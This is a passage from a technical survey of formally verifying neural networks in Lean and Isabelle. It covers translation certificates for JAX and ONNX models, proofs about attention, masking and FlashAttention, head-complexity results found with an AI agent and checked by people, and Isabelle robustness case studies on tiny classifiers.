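TorchLean also supports round trips, which send a model to PyTorch and back. A round trip can reveal lost or reordered parameters, but it misses errors that cancel out. If the exporter and the importer both transposed W1, the matrix would come back unchanged even though PyTorch had run a different network. George and colleagues maintain tests for mistakes that don't change shapes, such as a wrong padding convention or attention mask.

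Tools that read ONNX tend to have their own readers, and some were hard to build. Building *Vehicle* (2022), a tool that connects verifiers to proof assistants, required adding an ONNX reader to Marabou using undocumented C++ bindings.

### Certifying each translation from JAX

JAX is a Python library for numerical computing that Google and Anthropic, among others, use for large models. Before running a function, JAX *traces* it. It executes the Python code once with placeholder inputs of fixed shapes and records the operations in a small language called jaxpr. The example network could be a JAX function with the weights as arguments:

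```
def net(W1, W2, x):
    z = W1 @ x
    f = jnp.maximum(z, 0.0)
    return W2 @ f
```

In simplified notation, its trace for inputs of the right shapes is:

```
inputs  W1 : float32[2,2]   W2 : float32[1,2]   x : float32[2]
z = dot_general W1 x
f = max z 0.0
y = dot_general W2 f
return y
```

The library jax-lean, which Rush published in 2026, brings such programs into Lean. Sadek and Yilmaz (2026), in *Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation*, explain how it works and use it for a theorem about a pooling function. From one jaxpr, the library produces two Lean objects:

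- **A readable function**, `net`, written with ordinary tensor operations. This is the version that people use in proofs.
- **An imported program**, `net_ir`, which is a typed syntax tree of the jaxpr. An evaluator written in Lean computes its result over the real numbers, one operation at a time.

These are a shallow and a deep embedding of the same program. The library then generates a translation certificate, a Lean theorem stating that the two compute the same function:

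for all real tensors W1, W2 and x of these shapes, eval(net_ir, W1, W2, x) = net(W1, W2, x).

A tactic proves the theorem from lemmas about how the evaluator treats each operation, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. If a bug in the translator had transposed W1 in the readable function, the equation would be false, because with the example's weights the left side would be 1 at (0, 1) and the right side would be 2. The tactic would fail, and the user would have no certificate. The translator can therefore be complicated and unreliable without making later theorems unsound. Once a user has proved a property of `net`, rewriting with the certificate gives the same property for `net_ir`.

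The certificate relates two Lean objects. The jaxpr is a Python object that no Lean theorem can refer to, so the importer, which writes the jaxpr as `net_ir`, must still be trusted. The library produces the two Lean objects separately, so a random error in the importer would probably make the equation false. But if the evaluator and the translator shared an error, such as the same wrong meaning for `dot_general`, the equation would still hold and Lean would accept the certificate.

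Users also have to trust JAX's tracer to record the program that will actually run. The proof doesn't cover floating-point arithmetic or XLA, the compiler that turns the jaxpr into machine code. The importer drops conversions between number types, so a value that the original program rounds can stay unrounded in Lean. For example, converting 1 + 2^-12 to a 16-bit floating-point number rounds it to 1, but in Lean it stays 1 + 2^-12.

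Because the weights are arguments, the certificate holds for all weights and proves nothing specific to the trained ones. This is enough for structural properties, such as the one Sadek and Yilmaz proved. Proving a property of one trained network, such as y < 1.5, still requires entering its weights in Lean, with all the difficulties of reading numbers from a file.

Each certificate also covers only the shapes of one trace. Sadek and Yilmaz traced their function for inputs with three rows and with five, producing two 200-line Lean files. They proved their general theorem once for any number of rows, then showed that each readable function is an instance of it. A script regenerates both files and requires them to match the existing ones byte for byte, so nobody can alter them unnoticed. The final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

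The certified function differs slightly from the one people would run in practice. Implementations usually subtract the largest score before taking exponentials, to avoid overflow. This version starts its search for the maximum at −∞, which is not a real number, so jax-lean's semantics doesn't cover it. Sadek and Yilmaz tested this version numerically instead.

*JAX-Lean*, a project by lunsong, avoids importing by generating JAX code from Lean definitions. Users have to trust the code generator instead of an importer, and the approach doesn't help with models already written in Python.

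### A mechanised semantics for jaxpr

The evaluator in jax-lean covers a fragment of jaxpr without conditionals or loops. *Handling JAX* (Ebresafe, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a larger core of the language in Lean 4, with a type system and step-by-step execution rules. This core includes function calls, conditionals, while loops and scans, which apply a function along an array while updating a running state. Ebresafe, Zheng and colleagues believe theirs is the first formalization of a core jaxpr language. That seems right for a version with control flow and a full type system, although jax-lean's evaluator came slightly earlier.

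The preservation theorem states that a well-typed program keeps its type as it runs. The progress theorem states that a well-typed program that hasn't finished always has a rule that applies. Neither theorem guarantees termination, because a while loop can run forever.

Ebresafe and colleagues extend the language with effect handlers, a general mechanism for features such as exceptions and mutable state. Code inside a handler can perform an operation, and the handler determines what happens next. In their example, a division function performs the operation `throw` when the divisor is 0, and the handler continues the calculation with the value 0. JAX has no effect handlers, so a compiler has to remove them. For this example, it produces a conditional that returns 0 if the divisor is 0 and divides otherwise. Their main theorem, proved in Lean, is that the translation preserves the types and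 results of programs.

Operations inside a loop are harder to compile when the handler is outside it, because the rest of the calculation includes all the remaining iterations. The compiler supports two common cases: handlers that resume the calculation exactly once, as their last step, and handlers that never resume it. It can't compile a handler that resumes the calculation several times across a loop boundary.

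This work concentrates on control flow and doesn't import models. It covers a deliberately small set of primitives, so it would not specify what `dot_general` computes. It could still be useful to an importer, because anyone extending translation certificates to programs with loops would need an evaluator for loops and could prove that it agrees with the work's execution rules.

### Verifying, certifying or testing

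Besides a verified converter and a certificate for each translation, there is a cheaper option, which is to run the original model and the imported one on the same inputs and compare the results. Isabelle's package supports this with a command that imports test data as a constant of the logic. The three strategies miss different errors:

| Error | Verified converter | Certificate for each translation | Comparison on samples |
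|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake in translating one model | cannot occur | the certificate fails | found only if a sample exposes it |
| Wrong definition of an operator in the prover | missed | missed if both versions share it | usually found |
| Wrongly decoded weights | missed if decoding is outside the proof | missed | usually found |
| File is not the deployed model | missed | missed | found only if the deployed model is the one tested |

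Testing is weak at catching errors that affect only some inputs. Suppose an importer dropped the ReLU on the example network's second neuron, so that it computed y = 2·z2 − f1, which is x2 − 4·x1 on the input box. The results at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would still be correct: 0, 1 and −3. The only corner with a wrong result would be (1, 0), where the network would return −4 instead of −2. More generally, samples that all lie in one piece of a piecewise affine function do not test the other pieces.

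Because of rounding, two correct programs rarely produce exactly the same results. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* compares a training step in JAX with the same step in code generated from Lean, starting from identical parameters. For a simple network that classifies digits, the two losses agreed to about 2 × 10^-7. For a convolutional network with batch normalization, which rescales values by their variance across a batch, they agreed only to about 10^-4, because the two programs compute long sums in different orders. A tolerance of 10^-4 can hide a real error. For example, batch normalization divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. When the variance is 1, using 10^-4 for ε instead of 10^-5 changes the result by less than 0.00005, which is within the tolerance.

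However, a test compares the imported network with something outside the prover, which neither a correctness theorem nor a certificate does. A single run at (0, 1) would expose a misread `transB` that had survived both. Testing should therefore complement the proofs, even when the converter is verified.

The choice between the two kinds of proof depends mostly on how often the format changes and how many models people import. A verified converter needs new definitions and proofs whenever somebody adds an operator, but then handles any number of models without further proofs. With certificates, developers can rewrite the translator freely and only have to maintain the evaluator and its lemmas, but Lean has to check a new proof for every model and every shape. ONNX changes often, and researchers typically verify a handful of models at a time, which favours certificates. A company that certifies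 many versions of the same controller would probably benefit more from a verified converter, especially once SONNX's definitions are stable enough to build it on.

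## Attention and transformer components in Lean

The pooling function that Sadek and Yilmaz brought from JAX into Lean uses attention, as do transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer takes a sequence of vectors called tokens, each typically standing for a word or part of a word. Attention is the step that passes information between tokens. None of the layers defined so far resembles attention, which, unlike a ReLU network, is not piecewise affine.

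### Softmax, attention and masks

As in ONNX, softmax gives each score a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1:

softmax(s)_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_n)).

The scores 0 and ln 3 have exponentials 1 and 3, so their weights are 1/4 and 3/4. Attention uses weights like these to average other vectors, called values. If the two values are the numbers 2 and 6, the result is 2/4 + 18/4 = 5. With equal scores, it would be 4.

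The scores come from the tokens themselves. Multiplying a token by three trained matrices gives its query, its key and its value. The score that token i gives to token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √d, where d is the length of these vectors. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d)·V,

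where softmax applies to each row separately. Transformers run several of these computations side by side, each with its own matrices, and each one is called a head.

A mask is a table of true and false entries that determines which tokens may contribute to which outputs. Language models use a causal mask, which lets position i use position j only if j ≤ i, so a model can't predict a word by looking at it. Other masks block the filler rows that pad a short sequence to a fixed length. A blocked token must get a weight of exactly 0, and the remaining weights must add up to 1. The textbook method is to set the blocked scores to −∞.

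### Why attention is harder to formalise than a ReLU layer

As with sigmoids, the exponentials in attention cannot be calculated exactly with rationals, so proofs about concrete numbers have to use bounds. Suppose the scores of the values 2 and 6 differ by at most 0.1. The weight on 6 is then at most 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)). Since e^x ≥ 1 + x, this is at most 1/1.9, and the output is at most about 4.105. The true maximum is about 4.100, so the bound is close, but a transformer has a very large number of such steps.

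When a mask blocks every token, the softmax denominator is 0. A floating-point program returns NaN for 0/0, but Lean's mathematics library, mathlib, defines any real number divided by 0 as 0. A Lean definition that doesn't handle this case separately can therefore give 0 where the program gives NaN.

The scores also multiply inputs together, because the query and the key both depend on the input. A ReLU network multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. If tokens are single numbers and the query and key matrices are both 1, the score that token x gives to itself is x², which no finite list of affine pieces can represent. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that these products, not the softmax, make it hard to bound a head's output over a region. The problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens if the query and the keys can all vary within boxes, but an algorithm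 can find the exact worst case in polynomial time if the query is fixed.

A general theorem about attention should hold for every sequence length, because the same trained matrices work for any number of tokens. A traced program or an operator graph, however, has one fixed length.

### TorchLean's specification of attention

TorchLean's *Attention (spec layer)* defines attention by the formula above, for one sequence at a time and over any of TorchLean's number types. Lengths are parameters of the tensor types, so a single theorem can cover every length. The optional mask has one row per query and one column per key.

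Lean's real numbers don't include −∞, so TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a collection of small examples of common mistakes, records that e^(−∞) = 0 in mathlib's extended real numbers, which do include it. For ordinary tensors, it uses an equivalent definition in which a blocked entry gets a numerator of 0 before normalisation. With this definition, Lean proves that every future position gets a weight of exactly 0.

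The proof also requires a correct mask. TorchLean's *Causal attention mask laws* includes a lemma that the causal mask is true at row i and column j exactly when j ≤ i. The lemma follows directly from the definition, but it gives readers a short statement to check. A mask defined with j < i would have the same shape and type but would leave the first token with nothing to attend to.

*Flashlight* (2025), on compiling attention for graphics processors, gives both the plain softmax formula and the variant that subtracts the largest score to avoid overflow. Over the reals, the subtraction doesn't change the result, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. TorchLean defines softmax with the subtraction and proves that it agrees with the plain formula over the reals. It then uses the plain formula to prove that self-attention is equivariant, meaning that reordering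 the input tokens reorders the output rows in the same way. TorchLean's tensors are functions of an index, so reordering tokens only means renaming indices. The theorem covers attention without a causal mask, which would break the symmetry.

### The FlashAttention equality

For n tokens, the score matrix has n² entries, and moving them in and out of memory is slow. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, avoids storing the matrix by processing the keys in blocks called tiles. For each query it keeps the largest score so far, m, a running denominator, ℓ, and a running numerator, o. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) gives the update for a new tile:

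- m' = the larger of m and the tile's largest score
- ℓ' = e^(m − m')·ℓ + the sum of e^(s_j − m') over the tile
- o' = e^(m − m')·o + the sum of e^(s_j − m')·v_j over the tile

After the last tile, the output is o/ℓ. In the earlier example, the values are 2 and 6 and their scores are 0 and ln 3. With one key in each tile, the first tile gives m = 0, ℓ = 1 and o = 2. In the second, m' = ln 3, so the old sums are divided by 3. This gives ℓ' = 1/3 + 1 = 4/3 and o' = 2/3 + 6 = 20/3, so the output is 5, as before.

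Over the reals, the method is correct for any choice of tiles. After each step, ℓ is the sum of e^(s_j − m) over all the keys seen so far, and o is the same sum with each term multiplied by v_j. Multiplying the old terms by e^(m − m') rescales them to the new maximum m', so both facts still hold after the next step. At the end, e^(−m) cancels from o/ℓ.

George and colleagues state a theorem in TorchLean that a tiled operator with any tile sizes equals ordinary masked attention, and a matching theorem for gradients. In the simplified code they print, the tiled operator is defined as ordinary attention and the tile sizes play no part, so the theorem is weaker than it sounds. Its proof is `rfl`, Lean's way of proving that something equals itself. TorchLean's *FlashAttention Semantic Contract* describes its theorems as definitional equalities because the contract specifies the same mathematical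 stages as ordinary attention. Such a proof does not use the induction described in the previous paragraph.

The equality holds over whichever number type the specification uses, including floating-point types. This also suggests that it doesn't compare the tile-by-tile algorithm with the ordinary one. An actual tile-by-tile calculation rounds at different points, so the two results could be equal over the reals but would generally differ in floating point.

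A compiler can still rely on the theorem to replace a chain of separate operations in the graph with one fused operator, as long as both versions use the same mask convention. The theorem doesn't establish that the GPU code implements that operator. George and colleagues leave that code outside the proof and test it against the unfused version. According to *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the later description of TorchLean, GPU results come from LibTorch, PyTorch's C++ library, which the Lean proofs don't cover either.

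TorchLean includes proofs that backpropagation computes the correct derivative for single-head attention, unmasked multi-head attention and some of the surrounding layers. These proofs do not yet cover causally masked decoder blocks or a complete GPT-style model.

### Masked attention pooling

Sadek and Yilmaz prove more about a smaller operation, attention pooling. In some medical applications, the input is a "bag" of items with a single label, such as thousands of tiles cut from the image of one tissue slide. Attention pooling gives each item a score, applies softmax to the scores and returns the weighted average of the items' feature vectors. Bags differ in size, so programs pad them with filler rows to a common length. The result should not depend on the number of filler rows or the order of the rows.

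Filler rows are easy to handle incorrectly. Two items with values 2 and 6 and equal scores should pool to 4. Suppose a programmer sets the features of p filler rows to zero but leaves the rows in the softmax, and that all scores are 0. Each filler row adds nothing to the numerator but adds e^0 = 1 to the denominator, so the result is 8/(2 + p), which is 2 with two filler rows and 1 with six. The output for a bag then depends on the size of the largest bag processed with it.

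Row i has features x_i, a score s_i and a mask entry that is true for real items. The Lean definition leaves filler rows out of both sums.

- The mass w_i is e^(s_i) if the row is real and 0 otherwise.
- The masked feature v_i is x_i if the row is real and 0 otherwise.
- Z is the sum of all the masses, and D is Z if Z > 0 and 1 otherwise.
- The pooled output is the sum of all w_i·v_i, divided by D.

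D is the guarded normaliser. In the example, Z is 2 for every p, and the output stays at 4. If a bag has no real items, the numerator is 0, D is 1 and the output is 0.

The main theorems hold for any finite number of rows and any number of features. Reordering the rows, with their features, scores and mask entries kept together, doesn't change the output, because a finite sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Appending masked rows with arbitrary real features and scores doesn't change it either, because those rows add zero to each sum. The 79-line Lean file also contains proofs that the contents of masked rows don't affect the output and that a fully masked bag gives 0.

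A corollary covers scores computed from each item alone, whether by a linear layer or a deep network. It doesn't cover a transformer placed before the pooling step, because the transformer makes each item's vector depend on the others. Handling reordering in that case would require combining the corollary with an equivariance theorem like TorchLean's.

### A mask of −10^9

A common alternative is to replace the scores of filler rows with −10^9. In 32-bit arithmetic, the smallest positive number is 2^-149, so e^x rounds to 0 once x is below about −104. A filler row therefore gets a weight of exactly 0 if some real item has an ordinary score.

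Over the reals, e^(−10^9) is positive, although its first nonzero digit comes more than 400 million places after the decimal point. Call it t. With the values 2 and 6, scores of 0 and one filler row of value v, the output is

(8 + t·v) / (2 + t),

which equals 4 only if v = 4. The padding theorem is therefore false for this mask over the reals, even though the program gives the right answer.

The mask fails visibly when a bag is empty. All scores are then −10^9, and subtracting the largest makes them all 0, so the filler rows get equal weights. Sadek and Yilmaz ran this case in JAX with two masked rows, (1, 2) and (3, 4), along with several other cases. The correct output for their three-item test bag is about (2.057, 1.353).

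| Method | Two rows of zeros added | Two rows of NaN features added | Empty bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set filler features to zero only | (1.356, 0.892) | (1.356, 0.892) | (0, 0) |
| Set filler scores to −∞ | correct | NaN | NaN |
| Set filler scores to −10^9 | correct | NaN | (2, 3) |
| Set scores to −∞ and features to zero | correct | correct | NaN |
| The guarded definition | correct | correct | (0, 0) |

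The NaN results in the middle column arise because 0 times NaN is NaN, so a weight of 0 doesn't remove a NaN feature.

### From the theorem to two JAX programs

The translation certificates from the previous section connect the general theorem to the two traced JAX programs, whose inputs have three and five rows of two features (shapes [3, 2] and [5, 2]). For each program, Sadek and Yilmaz also need a lemma that its readable Lean function equals the general definition. A program that only set the filler features to zero would fail at this step, because its denominator would contain extra terms.

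The result on reordering concerns the three-row program alone: permuting its rows leaves its output unchanged. The padding result relates two separately traced programs. If someone appends two masked rows to any three-row input, the five-row program returns what the three-row program returns on the original. The proof goes through these steps:

1. Replace the five-row program with the general definition, using its certificate and the extra lemma.
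2. Rename its five row indices as three original indices and two filler indices, using the reordering theorem.
3. Remove the filler rows, using the padding theorem.
4. Return from the general definition to the three-row program.

The second step is the reason why they state the reordering theorem for two different index types instead of for permutations of one type.

These theorems are about real numbers, which limits what they establish about the code's safeguards. The JAX function guards against infinities and NaN by replacing masked scores with 0 before taking exponentials and masked features with 0 before multiplying. The real numbers include no infinities or NaN, so the theorems would still hold if a programmer deleted both safeguards. The guard on D is also redundant in Lean, where 0/0 is 0. The evidence for how the running program handles nonfinite padding comes from Sadek and Yilmaz's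 tests, which include up to 11 filler rows with NaN features and infinite scores, although they describe their specification as settling the question.

### How many heads a Boolean function needs

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about what attention can compute with any choice of weights. The model has one attention layer and no other hidden layers. It reads n bits followed by a fixed query token, and returns 1 if a linear function of the output at the query token exceeds a threshold. The head complexity of a Boolean function is the smallest number of heads for which some choice of weights gives the correct value on all 2^n inputs.

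A symmetric function depends only on the number k of ones in the input. By the theorem, its head complexity is exactly the number of times its value changes as k goes from 0 to n. The majority function on three bits has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, so one head is enough. Parity, which is 1 when k is odd, changes at every step and needs n heads.

The exponentials disappear from the proof because the inputs are bits. The query is fixed, so the score at position i depends only on the bit x_i. For a bit, e^(a·x) equals 1 + (e^a − 1)·x, which is affine. Each head contributes a fraction (A·x + b)/(C·x + d) with a positive denominator to the final score. Multiplying the sum of H such fractions by all their denominators gives a polynomial of degree at most H whose sign matches the score's on every input. Aspnes and colleagues showed in 1994 that a polynomial whose sign matches a symmetric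 function with c changes has degree at least c, so at least c heads are necessary.

To show that c heads are enough, one starts with a polynomial that changes sign where the function does, divides it by a positive polynomial of the same degree and splits the quotient into simple fractions. For parity on two bits, this can give

−4 − 15/(k + 1) + 35/(k + 2).

Its values at k = 0, 1 and 2 are −1.5, about 0.17 and −0.25, so it is positive only when exactly one bit is 1. Computing each of the two fractions takes one attention head.

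The question came from a small transformer trained on modular addition. A linear function could barely recover parity from any single head's output, but could recover it almost perfectly from all the heads together. The theorem makes this less surprising, since one head can compute only linear threshold functions and parity isn't one. It doesn't show that the trained model had to work this way, because the theorem's model leaves out feedforward layers, normalisation and depth, any of which might reduce the number of heads needed.

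For functions that aren't symmetric, the polynomial's degree is still a lower bound on the number of heads needed, but the actual number can be higher. Viswanathan and colleagues give a function of ten bits that needs more than two heads even though a polynomial of degree 2 is enough.

### Proofs written by AI agents

An AI agent running GPT-5.6 Sol found most of these results. The researchers gave it a precise description of the model and criteria for a complete answer, but no expected results or web access. It worked for about nine and a half hours, then wrote a first Lean formalisation in another 22 minutes. The ten-bit function came from a separate search that the researchers started and steered.

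Lean's kernel checks an agent's proofs as strictly as any others, but it doesn't check whether the statements express what was intended. The definition of "representable with H heads" requires one choice of weights that works for every input. If the agent had swapped the order of the quantifiers and allowed different weights for each input, no function would need any heads, because the threshold alone could produce the right answer each time. The upper bound would still be a theorem, but it would be worthless because it would hold trivially.

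In the project by Viswanathan and colleagues, people chose which theorems to keep and reorganised the code so that others could read it. A Lean expert compared the assumptions and scope of each formal statement with the claim in English. The team suggests that future projects also use Lean's comparator, which checks an agent's proof in a sandbox against a statement that a person has already reviewed.

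Having both a lower and an upper bound gives some extra protection against a mistake in the definition. If the definition made representation too easy, the lower bound would probably be false, and if it made representation too hard, the upper bound might fail. Two other groups found the same number of heads for parity, one of them in a model without position information. This makes a serious mistake in the definition unlikely, though the agreement covers only the symmetric case.

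*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), a paper on the theory of training, formalises its two central theorems in Lean with the help of language models. An appendix explains how the Lean versions correspond to those in the paper.

Gokden (2026), in *Power Law Graph Attention*, goes further and lists what Lean did not check. The paper studies a form of attention that puts a matrix G, computed from the input, between queries and keys, so that the scores come from Q·G·Kᵀ. Claude Fable 5 drafted the Lean code. Lean confirms that the scores are the ordinary ones when G is the identity matrix, and it checks several facts about standard transformer components:

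| Component | Checked in Lean | Not checked in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | weights are positive and add up to 1; two score lists give the same weights exactly when they differ by a constant | how fast the weights can change with the scores |
| Masked softmax | blocked entries are exactly 0 and the rest add up to 1 | finite masks that rely on rounding to 0 |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its mean and variance | adding a constant to every entry has no effect; an exact formula for the length of the result | how much the small constant added to the variance changes the result |
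| Rotary embeddings, which encode positions as rotations | rotations compose correctly; scores depend only on relative position if G commutes with the rotations | the full description of which matrices commute when a head has several rotation frequencies |
| Decoder | general properties of functions from token sequences to output rows | the actual decoder |

In a causal decoder, adding tokens at the end should not change the outputs at earlier positions. Formalising this as "whenever both runs produce a row at a position, the rows agree" is too weak, because a decoder that never produces any rows satisfies it. Gokden keeps a proof of this in the code and also requires the decoder to produce one output row per input token.

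### Theorems about one trained transformer

Each Lean theorem above either holds for every choice of weights or states that a suitable choice exists. Such theorems can establish that a mask works or that an architecture can represent a function, but not that a particular language model keeps its prediction when a few words change, because that depends on the model's trained weights. Gokden studies released models, but the claims about their trained weights, such as whether certain layers shrink differences between inputs, rest on measurements rather than Lean proofs.

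Guarantees for trained transformers already exist outside proof assistants. Some of the automated verifiers from the first section accept small vision transformers. Ataei computes certificates for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The user chooses a direction in the head's output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible next words, and a region in which the input tokens may vary. The certificate is an upper bound on the output in that direction across the whole region.

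The method replaces products of inputs with new variables under weaker constraints, and bounds the exponential below by its own curve and above by a straight line. On every head, the resulting bounds were tighter than those of CROWN, a standard form of bound propagation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each certificate covers only one head, with changes applied to that head's normalised input tokens. It doesn't cover how a change passes through the model's 12 layers.

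These certificates look like a promising route to a Lean theorem about trained weights. The method ends in a convex optimisation problem, and any valid solution of its dual problem proves an upper bound, so Lean could check the solution without trusting the solver that found it. Someone would first have to import the head's weights exactly and formalise Ataei's written proof that the optimisation problem covers every output of the head.

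## Properties proved of small trained networks and of whole classes of networks

To prove a property of one trained network, a user needs the network's weights in the prover and the property written as a formula. The Isabelle entry by Brucker and Stell provides a small library of such formulas and applies some of them to two imported networks. Both networks are tiny, so a reader can follow each proof to the end and see exactly which inputs it covers.

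### From a requirement to a formula

The library treats a network as a partial function N from lists of real numbers to lists of real numbers. If the input list x has the wrong length, N(x) has no value. In ordinary notation, the main properties are:

| Requirement | Formula | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs match the reference | for every listed pair (x, y), each entry of N(x) is within δ of the same entry of y | the listed ones |
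| The right class wins | for every listed pair (x, y), N(x) and y have their largest entry in the same position | the listed ones |
| The answer is never ambiguous | for every x, the largest entry of N(x) exceeds the next largest by at least δ | all |
| Similar inputs get similar results | for every x, if P(d(x̂, x)) then Q(N(x), N(x̂)) | all those that P selects |

With δ = 0, the first formula requires exact equality. Suppose the reference is (0, 1, 0) and the network returns (0.2, 0.9, 0.4). The first property fails for δ = 0.1, but the second holds because the middle entry is the largest in both lists. The gap between the two largest outputs is 0.5. If two entries tie for the largest, the library takes the first one, so (1, 1, 0) counts as the first class even though the gap is 0.

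The reference outputs can be *predictions*, which TensorFlow computed with the same network, or *expectations*, which are the answers a person wants. Agreement with predictions supports the claim that the network in Isabelle matches the one in TensorFlow, but not that the network is accurate, because a network that misclassifies every input also agrees with its own predictions.

The first two formulas can also hold vacuously. Isabelle pairs inputs with references until the shorter list ends, so an empty reference file leaves no pairs to check and makes both formulas true. Readers of such a theorem should examine the imported lists as well as the statement.

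In the last row, d is a distance, P is a condition on it and Q compares two outputs. Choosing "at most ε" for P and "same largest position" for Q gives local robustness for a classifier. The library defines four distances:

- **Hamming:** the number of entries that differ
- **Manhattan:** the sum of the absolute differences
- **Average difference:** the Manhattan distance divided by the number of entries
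- **Euclidean:** the square root of the sum of squared differences

The choice of distance affects the result. Near x̂ = (0, 1), the example network computes y = x2 − 4·x1. Within Manhattan distance 0.1, the most harmful change moves x1 alone by 0.1, which changes y by 0.4. The distance used in the first section is the largest change in any coordinate, so x1 and x2 can each move by 0.1 and y can change by 0.5. With the same ε, a network can therefore be robust for δ = 0.4 under Manhattan distance but not under the distance used in the first section.

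### The compass network

The first case study classifies 3-by-3 images by the direction in which an arrow points. There are four images:

```
 NW       NE       SE       SW
1 1 1    1 1 1    1 0 1    1 0 1
1 1 0    0 1 1    0 1 1    1 1 0
1 0 1    1 0 1    1 1 1    1 1 1
```

The network N has nine inputs, three hidden neurons and four outputs, with 46 weights and biases. Brucker and Stell trained it in TensorFlow and imported it into each of their Isabelle models. Their main theorems are that N gives its highest score to the first class on the NW image, the second on NE, the third on SE and the fourth on SW. They also prove that N(x) has a value exactly when x has nine entries, and that N's outputs match TensorFlow's predictions on the imported test inputs to within 0.000001.

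Brucker and Stell prove the four classifications with `eval`, the compiled-code method described earlier. This method works only for specific inputs. A Python test would have covered the same four images, but in rounded arithmetic.

The entry proves its result only for the four images, though a theorem about whole regions around them would not have been much harder. Every neuron in the network uses the identity as its activation, so the two layers together are a single affine map. The difference between two class scores is then c·x + c0 for some fixed vector c and number c0. If no pixel changes by more than ε, this difference changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in c. To prove that an arrow's classification survives all changes of that size, it would be enough to show that its score lead over each of the three rival classes exceeds the corresponding bound.

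Brucker and Stell also type the network into Isabelle by hand. For the graph of neurons, they prove that the hand-written network equals the imported one, which is a useful check on the importer. For the hand-written list of layers, they prove only that it is well formed, and its weights differ from the graph's, so the two definitions are different networks. For example, the graph has a weight of 0.9530481 from the second pixel to the third hidden neuron, but the second pixel's three weights in the hand-written list are about 1.399, −1.152 and −0.051. This doesn't affect the classification theorems, which are about the imported network.

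### A line classifier on a 2-by-2 grid

The second case study has real regions of inputs. The network receives a 2-by-2 greyscale image, with 0 for white and 1 for black, and decides whether it contains a horizontal line, a vertical line or no line. It has four inputs, 16 hidden neurons and three outputs. The hidden neurons use the binary step function, which is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 otherwise, so the Coq library's piecewise affine functions could not represent the network.

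The key lemma is a closed form: a formula for N with no layers left in it. Isabelle's automatic tactic `auto` finds it by unfolding the definitions and simplifying, which amounts to running the network on symbols instead of numbers. Let the pixels be a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The formula depends on them only through one number,

k = a + 2b + 4c + 8d.

The network outputs (0, 1, 0), meaning a horizontal line, if 2.5 < k ≤ 3.5 or 11.5 < k ≤ 12.5. It outputs (0, 0, 1), meaning a vertical line, if 4.5 < k ≤ 5.5 or 9.5 < k ≤ 10.5. Otherwise it outputs (1, 0, 0), meaning no line. For black-and-white images, k is the image read as a binary number. The top row alone gives 3, the bottom row 12, the left column 5 and the right column 10, so the network classifies all 16 such images correctly.

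Once Isabelle's simplifier knows the closed form, it can prove robustness by itself. The entry contains a theorem for each of the four lines, and each one covers every real-valued image in a box:

| Line | Black pixels | White pixels | Resulting k | k must be in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | at least 0.96 | at most 0.04 | 2.88 to 3.48 | (2.5, 3.5] |
| Bottom row | at least 0.96 | at most 0.04 | 11.52 to 12.12 | (11.5, 12.5] |
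| Left column | at least 0.95 | at most 0.05 | 4.75 to 5.5 | (4.5, 5.5] |
| Right column | at least 0.96 | at most 0.1 | 9.6 to 10.5 | (9.5, 10.5] |

The tolerances are about as large as they can be. For the top row, a tolerance of 0.05 would let k reach 3.6, and the theorem would be false. For the left column, 0.05 is exactly the limit, so the theorem has no margin at that corner and does not by itself establish what a program that rounds would return there.

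These proofs use only the simplifier, so the kernel checks every step. In the version with vectors and matrices, simplification alone does not finish the proofs, so Brucker and Stell add `normalization`, which runs compiled code, and `argo`, a solver for linear arithmetic.

Two further theorems show that, for every list of four real numbers, the output is one of the three vectors above and the gap between the two highest scores is therefore at least 1. This minimum gap, which Brucker and Stell present as a way to reduce the likelihood of ambiguous results, does not show that a result is correct. For example, if an image is white except for d = 0.375, then k = 3 and the network reports a horizontal line with the largest possible gap. As that pixel darkens from white to black, the answer changes from "no line" to "horizontal", back to "no line", then to "vertical" and back to "no line".

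Brucker and Stell warn that the network is not very resilient to changes in its input, which is consistent with their theorems. The four boxes make up about 0.003% of the space of greyscale images, and every image in them contains a line. The same method would also prove, for instance, that the network always classifies an image as "no line" if all its pixels are at most 1/6.

The example is also unusually easy because its closed form reduces to a condition on one number. In a typical trained network, the 16 neurons would depend on 16 different combinations of the pixels, and the closed form would not reduce this way. Brucker and Stell describe the network as trained in TensorFlow, but somebody may have set the first layer by hand. It would be surprising if gradient training produced weights in the exact ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8, especially since a step function has zero slope on both sides of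 the jump.

### Digits on a dot-matrix display

Brucker and Stell (2023) demonstrated an earlier prototype on a network, also trained in TensorFlow, that classifies digits on a dot-matrix display. The current Isabelle entry uses the compass and line networks as its worked examples.

Hamming distance is the natural measure for a display whose dots are either on or off, because it counts the faulty dots. The Isabelle entry has lemmas that turn a claim about all images within distance 1, 2 or 3 of a given one into a claim about images in which one, two or three named dots have changed. A display with 35 dots has about 34 billion possible images, but only 7,176 of them are within distance 3 of a given digit, so a prover could check them one at a time.

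This doesn't help with greyscale images, where even one changed pixel has infinitely many possible values. Stell (2025) describes three methods for such inputs in the Exeter doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning for High-Assurance Systems*. Closed-form verification, the symbolic execution used on the line classifier, gives an exact result. Interval analysis calculates with ranges of values, which scales better but gives only approximate bounds. Interval refinement combines the two by splitting the input region into smaller parts until the bounds are tight enough.

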